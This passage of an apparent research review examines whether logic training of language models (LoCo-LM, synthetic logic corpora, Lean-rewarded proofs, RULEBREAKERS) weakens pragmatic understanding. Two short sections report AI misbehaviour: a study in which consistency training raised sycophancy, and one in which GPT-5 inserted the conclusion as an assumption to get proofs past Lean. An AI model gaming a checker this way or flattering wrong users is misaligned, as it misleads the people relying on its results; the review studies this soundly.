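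Calanzone and colleagues tested each version with four pairs of answer words, although they appear to have trained with only two, "true/false" and "yes/no". The version trained on negation scored 0.92 and 1.00 with these two pairs, but 0.01 with "correct/incorrect" and 0.00 with "right/wrong". The combined version scored between 0.76 and 0.91 with all four pairs. This is useful evidence on whether logic training spreads to ordinary language, because the more varied training carried over at least to new answer words, while training on negation alone did not.

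One of the scores in the average, reverse self-consistency, is hard to interpret. It is supposed to test whether a model can reason from "if A, then B" to "if not B, then not A". In Calanzone and colleagues' example, Llama 2 70B rejects "an albatross is not a living thing" but accepts "an albatross is not an organism". They say that this breaks the rule "if an albatross is not a living thing, it is not an organism". But a material conditional is true whenever its first half is false, so these answers don't break the rule. Their formula for the score counts the same pattern as an error. If their code follows the formula, a model tested on the rule that birds are animals would lose marks for correctly answering that a dog is an animal and not a bird. The score would then reward models for reading "if" as "if and only if".

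Calanzone and colleagues also tested the trained models, without further changes, on EntailmentBank, a set of 302 chains of reasoning about elementary science. In one chain, melting is a phase change and the ice melts, so the ice undergoes a phase change. Phase changes don't alter mass, so the mass of the ice stays the same. Averaged over two prompts, the untrained model's consistency was 0.87 on the shortest chains and about 0.6 on longer ones, while the version trained on "if" rules scored 0.98 at every length.

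The high score means very little, because every statement in this test is true and a model that always answers "yes" would score 100%. The version trained on "if" rules answered "yes" to 2,557 of the 2,635 statements, and its other 78 answers were invalid. The untrained model gave invalid answers to more than half of the statements under the same prompt, so at least part of its low score comes from the format. The combined version is less prone to agreeing, but under the "true/false" prompt it labelled two thirds of these true statements false.

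To check fluency, Calanzone and colleagues measured perplexity on text from Wikipedia. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. It rose from 52.3 to 62.2 for the combined version, an increase of about 19%. They conclude that their method doesn't harm fluency. That is generous, although ordinary fine-tuning did far more damage. For a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, they report a perplexity of 78.22 both before and after training. An exact match to two decimal places would be surprising if training had changed the model's weights.

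### Does the loss work against pragmatic readings?

None of these tests measures how a model handles implicature. The statements are of the type "an albatross can fly", with no "some" or "possibly" and no speaker whose intentions a listener could work out. Perplexity doesn't measure it either, since a model could predict Wikipedia text well and still miss what a sentence implies. The experiments do provide a model before and after logic training. To test the argument about suppression, both versions would need to take a test such as the one by Jeretič and colleagues, which labels literal and pragmatic readings separately.

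The loss itself gives little reason to expect harm. Suppose a model treats "if Paul mows the lawn, he gets €50" as also meaning that he gets nothing if he doesn't mow. It then assigns all its probability to two combinations, in which Paul either mows and gets the money or does neither. The rule allows both, so the loss is zero. The loss is also zero for a model that treats "A or B" as meaning "A or B, but not both". In each case the pragmatic reading is stricter than the literal one, so anything that fits the pragmatic reading also fits the rule.

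A conflict does appear if the sentences inside the rule contain the weak word. For example, a rule might say that if "all the tests failed" is true, then "some of the tests failed" is true. A model that reads "some" as "some but not all" might give 0.9 to the first sentence and 0.1 to the second. The allowed total would be 0.19 and the loss 1.66, so training would push the model towards the literal reading. The same would happen with a rule that leads from "tariffs for France will go up" to "tariffs for France or some other country will go up". BeliefBank's rules connect plain properties such as being a bird and being an animal, so LoCo-LM as published doesn't do this. Extending the method to rules about "some" and "or" would train models directly against pragmatic readings, at least in answers to the question "Is the fact true?".

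So if the published method suppresses pragmatic judgement, it must do so through side effects. The method has side effects, such as the lost sensitivity to "not", but nobody has looked for this one. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give another reason to look. They applied seven kinds of consistency training, none based on logical rules, to 108 models that they had deliberately given faults. The training usually reduced reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. But it usually increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12 to 42% of runs. Much of the improvement in other faults came from training a model on its own answers, without any selection for consistency. An experiment would therefore need a comparison model, given the same amount of fine-tuning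 without the rules, to show that logic caused a change in pragmatic judgement.

### Consistency training since LoCo-LM

In *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) also want developers to reward models for how well their answers to related questions fit together, instead of scoring every answer separately. Entailment is one of the relations they would reward. They acknowledge that a model might avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious to be useful, and that consistency training could hurt performance on tasks that need sensitivity to context. They call the second problem an open empirical question, and the critics at Sheffield agree that this evidence is missing.

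In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) use the semantic loss to evaluate models rather than train them. They point out that an "if" rule is weak because it allows three of the four combinations of true and false, so a model with no knowledge would satisfy it with a probability of 0.75. They counted how often models beat that figure, and larger models often did worse. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 79.7% for the smallest model to 45.2% for the largest. The larger models tended to give more probability to a specific premise, such as "a golden retriever is a dog", than to its broader consequence, "a golden retriever is a mammal".

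Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. The explanation may be pragmatic. They measured how likely a model is to continue a sentence with a given word, not whether it answers "yes" to a question. Someone describing a golden retriever would normally say "dog" rather than "mammal" because "dog" is more informative. A loss that made "mammal" at least as likely as "dog" would work against this preference. Listeners rely on such preferences when they infer "not all" from "some". LoCo-LM mostly avoids the problem by asking yes-or-no questions. Richardson and colleagues didn't train models with the loss at scale, so the danger is still hypothetical.

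Some newer methods use similar terms to LoCo-LM but have little to do with the meaning of "if". *Weather-R1* (2026) presents "LoCo-RFT", which rewards a weather model when its written reasoning supports its final answer. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when its description of its own behaviour matches what it does. Yoon and colleagues train models specifically on negation. The more confident the model was before "not" was added, the more its answer must change. They report fewer negation errors and less damage to general abilities than with standard fine-tuning.

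The clearest conflict between logical consistency and reading in context appears in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that judge whether a chatbot's reply breaks any of a set of rules. Logically, a reply that breaks at least one rule breaks the set. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that a reply recommending melatonin for a ten-year-old broke a rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57 rules. All six models in the study were generally more lenient when given the full set.

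Liao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Gemma 4 31B when its verdict on a whole set of rules matched its verdicts on the individual rules. On new cases, the rate of inconsistency fell from 0.709 to 0.375. The model changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules. The change is an improvement if the rules are meant to be absolute. But lawyers often read one provision in light of the others, and some of the leniency that training removed may have been sensible interpretation. The method rewards agreement with the isolated readings, and Liao and colleagues say it would be equally valid to train the isolated readings to match the contextual ones.

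## Training on generated and filtered logical reasoning

LoCo-LM's semantic loss adjusts a model's yes-or-no answers to short factual questions. Developers can also teach logic by giving a model thousands of worked arguments to imitate, or by letting it write its own arguments and keeping or rewarding the good ones. Chan and colleagues also object to this kind of training, because it steers a model towards reasoning that obeys formal rules. It uses full sentences with "if", "or" and "and", so it could affect how a model uses these disputed words more directly than training on short factual questions does.

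### Arguments written by a program

Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, suspect that models reason badly partly because they learn from human writing. Online debates contain many fallacies and biases, and people usually think by reflex. The researchers' remedy, Additional Logic Training, further trains a pretrained model on arguments generated by a computer program, so the logic is always correct. The reflexes they want to correct overlap with the ones Chan and colleagues want to keep, since a listener who infers "not all" from "some" isn't following a rule of deduction either.

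The generator follows four design principles. First, the content should be arbitrary. A model trained on a rule applied only to true statements about the Earth might learn to use the rule only for the Earth, so the generator builds its statements from about 100,000 dictionary words, without regard to truth. Second, the data should include conclusions that don't follow. In early experiments, models that had learned to derive H from "F and G" and "if F and G, then H" often derived H when given F without G.

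The third principle is to cover many rules. A small set of basic rules is enough to derive every valid inference in first-order logic, so the generator chains these rules in arguments of up to eight steps. It also uses some ready-made rules, such as contraposition, which turns "if F, then G" into "if not G, then not F". The fourth principle is to vary the English, because models trained on only one phrasing may learn to respond only to it.

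The generator starts with formulas. It picks a rule at random, then attaches other rules whose conclusions supply the premises it needs, until the argument is long enough. It then adds as many as 20 distractors, statements that look useful but lack something the argument requires. Finally, it picks an English template for each formula and fills in the content. For example, "F and G imply H" might become "the eclipse and the audit result in the picnic". If the facts also include both the eclipse and the audit, "the picnic happens" is labeled "proved". If they include only the eclipse, it is labeled "unknown". The third label is "disproved", and each label covers a third of the data.

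Morishita and colleagues trained the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 on 100,000 of these problems. The model saw the facts and the hypothesis and learned to write the steps and the label. It did not learn to write the facts themselves, since that might have taught it to assert invented ones. They then tested it on 31 benchmarks. The larger model improved in every group:

| Benchmarks | Llama 3.1 70B before | After |
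|---|---|---|
| Logic | 57.4 | 66.1 |
| Mathematics | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| Programming | 46.2 | 52.4 |
| Natural language inference | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| Other, such as common sense and science | 67.7 | 68.5 |

Natural language inference matters most here. The task is to decide whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither, and the test by Jeretič and colleagues uses the same format. The gains came from three of the four benchmarks in this group. On the fourth, SNLI, the score fell from 82.6 to 82.3, which is within the margin of error.

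SNLI is a useful check because its labels reflect how people ordinarily read short descriptions. One item pairs a sentence about a church choir singing at a church with one about a choir singing at a baseball game, and the expected label is "contradiction". Both sentences could be true if there were two choirs or two occasions, but people assume they describe the same scene. The model got this item wrong before training and right afterwards. If training had made the model generally more literal, it should have started labeling such pairs "neutral", and its SNLI score should have dropped. This is fairly good evidence against a general loss of ordinary understanding.

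None of the 31 benchmarks is designed to test implicature, so the results provide little evidence about it. BBH, a collection of difficult tasks, includes one on sarcasm and one on how people judge causes, but Morishita and colleagues report only its total score. They have released the trained model, so anyone could run the test by Jeretič and colleagues on it and on the original Llama. That would be an easy way to get some of the missing evidence.

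### A safeguard against forgetting

Training on invented facts might overwrite real ones. To prevent this, Morishita and colleagues used an optimiser called Recall Adam, which penalises large changes to the pretrained weights. They consider it critical to the method, but they report results without it only for an older set of logic problems with two rules and a vocabulary of at most 100 words. With Recall Adam, training on that set barely changed the 8B model's average, from 47.9 to 48.1. Without it, the average fell to 43.5. The 70B model lost only 1.2 points.

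The training seems to have damaged how the unprotected 8B model reasons and compares sentences more than what it knows. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, barely moved, from 65.3 to 64.9. But it lost 10.5 points in mathematics and 7.6 in natural language inference, and its score on BBH when it had to reason without worked examples fell from 36.5 to 6.3. These results don't fit very well with Morishita and colleagues' view that the model forgot facts.

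Narrow logic training made a model worse at natural language inference, the task of judging how everyday sentences relate. This loss resembles the harm that Chan and colleagues predict, but the model may only have started answering in the style of the puzzles, and training on any narrow set of exercises might have the same effect. The penalty removed the loss, so it is a plausible safeguard for developers who fear that logic training will suppress pragmatic judgement, although nobody has checked whether it protects the ability to understand implicature in particular.

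### "Leads to" and "unknown"

The templates translate "F implies G" as "if F, then G", but also as "F leads to G", "F results in G" and "F causes G". All of these stand for the material conditional, so the same rules apply to them. By contraposition, "the storm leads to the flood" yields "the absence of the flood leads to the absence of the storm". This is wrong as a causal claim, because the absence of a flood is a sign that there was no storm but doesn't prevent one. The basic rules even permit a step from "the flood happens" to "the storm leads to the flood", without any evidence about storms. The result has the same form as the interest-rate sentence in Chan and colleagues' table, but with causal wording. Morishita and colleagues don't report how often the generator produces such steps.

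A model that learned these lessons would misread the literal meaning of "leads to", which includes causation, and that is a worse problem than missing an implicature. Suppose the evidence shows that crime rose in every town that opened a casino. This supports "if a town opened a casino, its crime rose", but it doesn't show that the casinos led to the rise. Passing off a correlation as a cause is a common way to mislead, and a checker that treated the two claims as equivalent would miss it.

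The causal templates don't seem to be worth this risk. Morishita and colleagues also trained the 8B model on a version of the data with one English phrasing for each formula. Its average fell only from 52.0 to 51.3, and its logic score stayed at 52.2. A developer could probably remove "leads to" and "causes", keep several ways of saying "if", and lose even less.

The unsupported conclusions are more clearly useful. To catch the engineer's misleading report, a checker has to notice that a log listing ten failures doesn't show that other tests passed. Morishita and colleagues' distractors give practice at this, because the model has to recognise that a premise is missing and answer "unknown". Without distractors, the 8B model's logic score fell from 52.2 to 49.9.

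But the "unknown" label also works against conditional perfection. Suppose the facts say that mowing the lawn results in payment and that nobody mows the lawn. Most people would conclude that nobody gets paid, but the correct label is "unknown". LoCo-LM's semantic loss would not penalize a model for reading "if" as "if and only if". Here that reading would produce a wrong answer, so training would push the model away from it. There is a faint sign in the results that this may hurt natural language inference, where the 8B model scored slightly higher without distractors, at 71.1 compared with 70.7.

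The puzzles' content is so strange that a model could easily learn to apply strict rules only to them. However, the training also improved results on benchmarks with realistic sentences, so at least some of the learning carries over. It becomes harder to argue that the side effects of logic training will stay within the puzzles as its benefits spread more widely.

### Valid steps that go nowhere

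In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on problems from the same family, with solutions written in plain English or in one of several symbolic styles. English worked best overall. On Multi-LogiEval, a set of logic problems that the models hadn't trained on, Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.5% before this training, 71.3% after training on English solutions, and 59.7% after training on solutions that define symbols and then reason with them.

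The table gives the percentage of Llama's solutions in which every reasoning step passed each check. The untrained model had worked examples in its prompt.

| Training | Every step is valid | Every step is used later | Every step is a single inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 17.4 | 1.6 |
| English solutions | 40.9 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Symbolic solutions | 35.0 | 15.4 | 24.7 |

After training on English solutions, the models' steps were far more often valid but less often relevant. The drop in relevance was larger for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 35.1% to 5.4%. Grice expected speakers to keep to the point, and a standard complaint about pure logic is that it allows endless true but pointless conclusions. The trained models seem to draw more conclusions of this kind, at least when writing proofs. But a longer solution has more chances to contain an unused step, so length alone may explain part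 of the drop.

Zhou and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states to find out how early the correct answer becomes detectable. Fine-tuning changed this very little, and they conclude that fine-tuning mainly affects how models write out their steps. If they are right, logic training may change a model's default reading less than Chan and colleagues fear.

### Filtering reasoning step by step

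Another approach is to have a model write the training data and discard the bad parts. Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Logical Reasoning in Language Models via Symbolically-Guided Monte Carlo Process Supervision*, developed a method that works as follows:

1. A large model solves logic problems in a fixed format. It states a plan, takes an action such as translating a sentence into first-order logic, and records the result.
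2. To judge a step, the large model gets the solution up to that point and finishes it ten times. If at least one attempt reaches the right answer, the step counts as correct.
3. A smaller model learns to predict these judgements from 12,448 steps. A model of this kind, which scores single steps instead of only the final answer, is a process reward model.
4. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters write their own solutions. Tan and colleagues keep a solution only if the process reward model approves every step and the final answer is right.
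5. The small models train on the solutions that remain, either by imitating about 15,000 of them or by DPO on 21,000 pairs of better and worse ones.

The test in the second stage is very lenient. One of the two problem sets has only two possible answers, so if the model guessed on all ten attempts, the chance of at least one right answer would be 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%. With the three answers of the other set, FOLIO, it would still be 98%. The model doesn't guess at random, and a bad step may lead all ten attempts to the same wrong answer, but a strong model can often recover from an error. A step therefore counts as "correct" if it didn't stop a strong model from reaching the answer, which is a much weaker requirement than validity. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee correct steps, and that it may reject good steps when the rest of the problem is hard. The models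 learn a formal style of reasoning, but formal rules are enforced much more loosely than in Morishita and colleagues' data.

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a stricter source of training data. The method translates correct and faulty chains of symbolic reasoning into English, using the same names and background for both, so that they differ mainly in their logic.

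Imitation with Tan and colleagues' method raised Llama 3.1 8B from 53.4% to 63.2% and Qwen 2.5 7B from 57.8% to 68.1% on FOLIO, whose problems experts wrote in fairly natural English. But a comparison method with the same kind of filtering and no symbols brought both models to 61.3%, so the symbols gave Llama about four more correct answers out of some 200. DPO usually did worse than imitation. The DPO version ranks solutions by multiplying the scores of their steps, which penalises length. Five steps that each score 0.95 give a product of 0.77, while fifteen give 0.46.

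Larger models benefited from the symbolic format without any training. GPT-5's score on FOLIO rose from 81.9% to 85.8% when Tan and colleagues prompted it to use the format. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so it can't suppress anything permanently. For strong models, prompting may provide much of the benefit of logic training without the risk that concerns Chan and colleagues.

Tan and colleagues also tested their models on fact-checking, which makes their experiment unusually relevant. They used three sets of 500 claims, with each claim paired with evidence. The table shows accuracy for models trained to imitate symbolic solutions and for a comparison method that doesn't use symbols.

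| Model and training | Vitamin C (Wikipedia edits) | Climate-FEVER (climate claims) | PHEMEPlus (Twitter rumours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, without symbols | 82.0 | 76.1 | 73.5 |
| Llama, symbolic | 86.1 | 78.3 | 72.0 |
| Qwen, without symbols | 54.3 | 37.7 | 26.1 |
| Qwen, same, with a reasoning prompt | 76.8 | 56.2 | 59.7 |
| Qwen, symbolic | 81.9 | 58.1 | 60.4 |

Qwen's apparent gains of 20 to 34 points are misleading because the comparison model was malfunctioning and sometimes inserted ".imgur.com" into its answers. It recovered when prompted to reason in steps, which reduces the gains to 5.1, 1.9 and 0.7 points. Tan and colleagues say that no model trained on symbolic solutions had this problem, but their results for Qwen after symbolic DPO are just as low, at 51.5, 33.3 and 22.8, and recover with the same prompt. The fault therefore probably comes more from DPO on Qwen than from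 the absence of symbols.

Tan and colleagues don't report how the models did on these claims before any training, which is the main gap in the evidence on suppression. The comparison method also trains on logic problems, so we can't tell from the results whether logic training itself helps or hurts fact-checking. The claims are also true, false or unverifiable in the ordinary sense, so a claim that is true but misleading would count as true. Still, these models checked real claims after logic training, and the symbolic versions mostly did better. A test for suppression could keep the setup, add the untrained models and include claims that are true but misleading.

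### Rewarding proofs

A proof checker can be stricter than the ten attempts. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean 4, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. For each problem, the model has to argue three cases: that the statement is true, that it is false, and that the premises don't determine which. If the model claims that either of the first two cases succeeds, it has to give a Lean proof for that case.

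In one of their examples, Elian is experienced and sophisticated. If he is experienced, he can't both lack refinement and be sophisticated, so he doesn't lack refinement. He either lacks refinement or has good taste, so he has good taste. He can't have both good and bad taste, so he doesn't have bad taste. The case for "false" should contain this proof, and the other two cases should conclude that they fail.

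The model trains by reinforcement learning on groups of eight attempts at the same problem. Each attempt earns a reward for the right final answer and the right format. Each of the three cases also earns separate rewards for the right verdict, for a proof that Lean accepts, and for consistency between the two. A correct verdict of "true" with a failed proof earns the verdict reward but not the proof reward. The case for "unknown" gets no proof reward, since failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. At test time, the model can also use Lean's error messages to repair a failed proof up to three times.

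Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 90.0% to 96.5% for Qwen3 8B and from 56.5% to 67.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. For both models, the inputs already included a translation into Lean, which alone had raised Qwen3 from 80.7% to 90.0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the final answer and format then raised Qwen3 to 92.7%, but random rewards raised it to 91.9%, so most of that gain didn't depend on rewarding correct answers. The separate rewards for the three cases clearly do affect the model, however. Qwen3 reached 93.7% with them before any repairs, and its accuracy fell to 72.8% when Chen and colleagues swapped the rewards for "true" and "false".

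Chen and colleagues also tested the models without letting them write any reasoning. Training raised Qwen3 8B's score from 69.0% to 73.6% and Llama's from 40.1% to 50.3%. This goes against the hopeful reading of Zhou and colleagues' results, because training on written proofs changed the answers that models give without written reasoning. However, most of Qwen3's gain also appeared with ordinary reinforcement learning. All the questions were logic problems, so it remains unclear whether the change extends to how a model interprets "some" in a news report.

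The choice of problems makes this harder to find out. Chen and colleagues kept a problem labelled true or false only if Lean had accepted a proof of that answer. One of their sources is e-SNLI, which adds explanations to SNLI. The pair about the choir could stay in the data only if the translation stated that both sentences describe the same choir at the same time, because otherwise there would be no proof of a contradiction. Chen and colleagues applied the same filter to the test problems, so a model could lose the ability to make such assumptions for itself and its score would hardly change.

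### Whether the translation is faithful

Like other provers, Lean checks only the formulas it receives, so a model could mistranslate a premise or add the conclusion as an assumption and still produce a valid proof. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, investigated whether models exploit this. They gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both now old models. In some runs they asked for a proof of a particular answer, and in others they also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

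Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating when the models wrote the translation and the proof together. The models usually reported failure when asked to prove something that didn't follow. A judge model examined 124 cases in which a valid proof led to an answer that differed from the official one, and rated the translation faithful in 95. If those ratings are right, the official answers in those 95 cases don't follow from strict logic. Kim and colleagues also found some plain errors in the problem sets, such as contradictory premises. But the judge model sometimes missed bad translations. In one problem, it missed that DeepSeek-R1 had turned "a design by Max" in the conclusion into a design that Max adores.

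Splitting the work into two stages caused more trouble. The model first translated the problem, then had to prove the result without changing the translation. GPT-5 broke this rule in 107 of 909 runs by adding assumptions, and in more than half of the cases that Kim and colleagues classified, the added assumption was the conclusion. GPT-5 tended to do this after a failed proof attempt, and a simple comparison of the two stages exposes the change. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added assumptions, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise in the first stage, and neither the comparison nor the judge model detected those errors reliably.

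One problem from the two-stage runs shows how hard it is to define a faithful translation. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics, which were in Tokyo. The official answer is "true". GPT-5 translated the premise as a statement about a place, and then couldn't prove anything about the Games. DeepSeek-R1 translated it as a statement about the Games, which made the proof trivial. Kim and colleagues count DeepSeek-R1's translation as an error, although almost any reader would understand the sentence that way. The best solution is probably the one they suggest, a literal translation plus a rule that medals won at the location of the Games were won at the Games. The rule makes the reader's assumption explicit, so that someone can question it.

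In VeriLogic, translation comes before training, so the model has little opportunity to cheat by changing the premises. But if a translation is wrong, training rewards proofs about the wrong statement, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Lean can't detect such errors. The share of translations that Lean accepted rose from 58.0% to 99.6% during their repair rounds, which shows that the formulas were well formed but not that they matched the English.

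Even a perfect literal translation wouldn't help with the engineer's report. If the log shows that every test failed, Lean will accept a proof of the literal reading and a disproof of the pragmatic one. Both are correct, so a reward based on whether Lean accepts a proof doesn't train a model to consider which reading a listener would have in mind.

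## Models that apply a rule where people would not: RULEBREAKERS and everyday conditionals

A proof checker such as Lean accepts an argument because of its form, regardless of what the words mean. People also use what they know about the subject. Suppose you hear that Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and then learn that she isn't in Sweden. By disjunctive syllogism, the rule that "A or B" and "not B" together imply A, Anne must be in Stockholm. But hardly anyone who knows that Stockholm is in Sweden would draw that conclusion.

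Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao turned arguments like this into a test for language models in *RULEBREAKERS* (2025), the year before their position paper on fact-checking. The inference about Anne is valid because the conclusion couldn't be false if both premises were true. But the premises can't both be true, since anyone outside Sweden is also outside Stockholm. A rulebreaker is therefore valid but never sound, unlike the tariff claims, which are sound but still misleading. A fact-checker that has correctly verified its premises should never encounter a rulebreaker, so the test is mainly useful for measuring how rigidly a model applies rules.

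### How the test works

The test uses disjunctive syllogism and modus tollens, which leads from "if A, then B" and "not B" to "not A". Each rulebreaker has a matched item in which the same rule gives a sensible conclusion:

| Rule | Rulebreaker | Matched item |
|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive syllogism | Anne plays either the trumpet or some kind of brass instrument. She doesn't play any brass instrument. So she plays the trumpet. | The same, with "stringed instrument" in place of "brass instrument". |
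| Modus tollens | If Anne is in France, she is not in Paris. Anne is in Paris. So she is not in France. | The same, with "Germany" in place of "France". |

Chan and colleagues generated the items from templates. They paired 183 countries with their capitals and combined each pair with six phrases, such as "was born in" and "will be visiting". They also paired 91 things with their types, such as goose and bird, and combined each pair with two verbs. Using five names and both rules, they produced 12,800 rulebreakers and the same number of matched items.

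Each model is asked whether the conclusion follows. It gets credit for a pair only if it answers "no" to the rulebreaker and "yes" to the matched item, so random guessing would score 25% and always answering "yes" would score 0%. To check the models' knowledge of geography, Chan and colleagues had each one complete sentences such as "Stockholm is in". They dropped 20 cities for which at least one model gave an unexpected answer. For example, some models treated Georgetown as the university rather than the capital of Guyana.

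The table gives percentages averaged over ten wordings of the question. All seven models are now old.

| Model | Rulebreakers rejected | Matched conclusions accepted | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 73.6 | 86.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 49.7 | 100.0 | 49.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.3 | 91.0 | 47.6 |
| Phi-3 medium | 38.2 | 89.6 | 29.2 |
| Phi-3 mini | 21.1 | 99.7 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4o | 15.1 | 100.0 | 15.1 |
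| Gemma 2 27B | 7.1 | 100.0 | 7.1 |

Five of the seven models accepted more than half of the rulebreakers. Gemma, GPT-4o and Phi-3 mini accepted nearly every matched conclusion and were the worst at detecting when the rule led to nonsense. On modus tollens items about types, such as trumpets and brass instruments, GPT-4o got 0.2% of the pairs right. Llama 3 8B did best, but its score varied by more than 40 points between wordings.

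Strictly speaking, the models may have been right. Some versions of the question use the word "entail", and by the textbook definition the premises do entail the conclusion. Adding the geography makes the premises contradict each other, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction, including that Anne is in Peru. However, Chan and colleagues found no consistent difference between strict words such as "entail" and looser ones such as "support". Telling the models to use their factual knowledge helped only slightly or made the results worse.

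A larger change to the wording did help. Chan and colleagues introduced the premises with "Suppose we are told that" and "However, as a matter of fact", and asked whether the conclusion was correct given the context and common sense. GPT-4o's score rose to 31.9% and Gemma's to 31.3%, so the original wording explains some of the failures. But GPT-4o still accepted about two thirds of the rulebreakers, and the claim that someone in Paris isn't in France is wrong under any sensible meaning of "correct".

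Some models may also tend to say "yes". Every item in the test has a valid form, so a model that agrees with everything would give the same answers as one that follows the rules. Chan and colleagues partly dealt with this by having the models write their own conclusion or answer "nothing follows". Gemma, GPT-4o and Phi-3 mini still did very well on the matched items and badly on the rulebreakers, which suggests that they were applying the rules. Mistral answered "nothing follows" so often that its near-perfect score on rulebreakers in this version means little.

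Chan and colleagues didn't test their items on a group of people, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-4o's 15%. They rely on three earlier psychological studies, with 28, 80 and 41 participants, that used a few dozen handwritten examples. In the largest, by Quelhas and Johnson-Laird (2016), participants listed the possibilities that various "or" sentences allowed, judged conclusions, and drew their own. They generally avoided conclusions that contradicted the premises. This result supports the view that people would reject rulebreakers, but it doesn't establish how often they would.

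### Why the models fail

Chan and colleagues suggest that a model may be unsure of the facts or may give too little weight to the second premise, such as "Anne is in Paris". Either way, the model would treat "Paris" and "France" like letters in a formula.

To measure how well a model knew a capital, RULEBREAKERS used the probability the model gave to the right country after a prompt such as "Paris is in". For most models, this probability was slightly higher for the pairs the model got right, for example 0.906 compared with 0.872 for Phi-3 mini. Failures were most common with places such as Funafuti, the capital of Tuvalu, and successes with places such as New Delhi and Tokyo. One of the earlier studies found a similar pattern in people, who reject these conclusions more often when they know the places. But for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, the probability was higher for the pairs they got wrong,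 and Gemma knew the capitals best but had the lowest score. Gaps in knowledge therefore explain little of the difference between models.

The evidence about the second premise is similar. Chan and colleagues estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to a model's answer. By their attention measure, the second premise contributed more, relative to its length, in the two Llama models than in the other four, and the Llama models also had the best test scores. Gemma is a large exception to this correlation, since it came third on the measure and last on the test. The comparison also covers only six models, and no experiment changed the weight of the second premise to test its effect on the scores.

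All six models for which Chan and colleagues could measure confidence were less confident when they wrongly answered "yes" to a rulebreaker than when they rightly answered "yes" to a matched item. Llama 3 8B's average confidence was 77% when it was wrong and 90% when it was right. Gemma's gap was small, at 98% and almost 100%. So the difference between the items affected the models' confidence, but usually not enough to change their answers. If the errors occur because this effect is too weak, further training could plausibly make the problem better or worse.

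### A model before and after logic training

Chan and colleagues report a small test of logic training in an appendix. Using the more helpful wording, they compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that someone had fine-tuned on a set of propositional logic problems and published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They also tested GPT-3.5 with several reasoning methods that don't involve training.

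| Model | Rulebreakers rejected | Matched conclusions accepted | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 65.7 | 94.7 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on logic | about 20 | 97.2 | 19.0 |
| GPT-3.5, answering directly | 90.9 | 59.9 | 50.8 |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning in steps first | 71.8 | 91.8 | 65.4 |
| GPT-3.5 with Logic-LM | 32.6 | 94.6 | 30.8 |
| GPT-3.5 with SymbolicCoT | 10.5 | 91.3 | 9.5 |

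The Llama result is a large drop, in the direction that Chan and colleagues later warned about in their position paper, though that paper doesn't mention the result. It comes from one model that somebody else trained, and the RULEBREAKERS paper doesn't describe the problems used in training. It also has no comparison model with the same amount of fine-tuning on something other than logic. The trained model accepted more conclusions of both kinds, so it may partly have learned to say "yes". The puzzles by Morishita and colleagues guard against that by including "unknown" and "disproved" answers, but their arbitrary statements also teach a model to ignore content. Testing their published model on RULEBREAKERS would show which effect is stronger.

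GPT-3.5 became similarly rigid, without any change to its weights, when it was used with Logic-LM or SymbolicCoT. Both methods have the model translate the problem into symbols, but Logic-LM passes the resulting formulas to an external solver, while SymbolicCoT has the model reason with the symbols itself. When Logic-LM's formulas ran successfully, the system rejected only 6% of the rulebreakers. The formulas represent "Anne is in Paris" and "Anne is in France" as two unrelated letters, so the solver can't detect the contradiction. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning also made GPT-3.5 accept more rulebreakers, but it improved the paired score because the model had been rejecting too many good conclusions. A developer can undo this kind of rigidity by changing the prompt or removing the solver, which wouldn't undo rigidity that comes from training.

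### Knowledge or pragmatics?

Rejecting a rulebreaker depends more on ordinary knowledge than on pragmatic judgement. No speaker is hinting at anything, and the fact that Paris is in France isn't an implicature that someone could withdraw. A logic program could catch the problem by adding "anyone in Paris is in France" to the premises and checking whether they contradict each other. This check has to be explicit, because a prover such as Z3 that only searches for a counterexample will find none when the premises conflict, and so will accept any conclusion.

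Some logic training might therefore make models better at rejecting rulebreakers. "If something is a trumpet, it is a brass instrument" is the kind of rule LoCo-LM was trained on. A model that had learned to apply such rules consistently should more readily infer that nobody can play the trumpet without playing a brass instrument. Even a clear improvement wouldn't show that the model understood what speakers imply.

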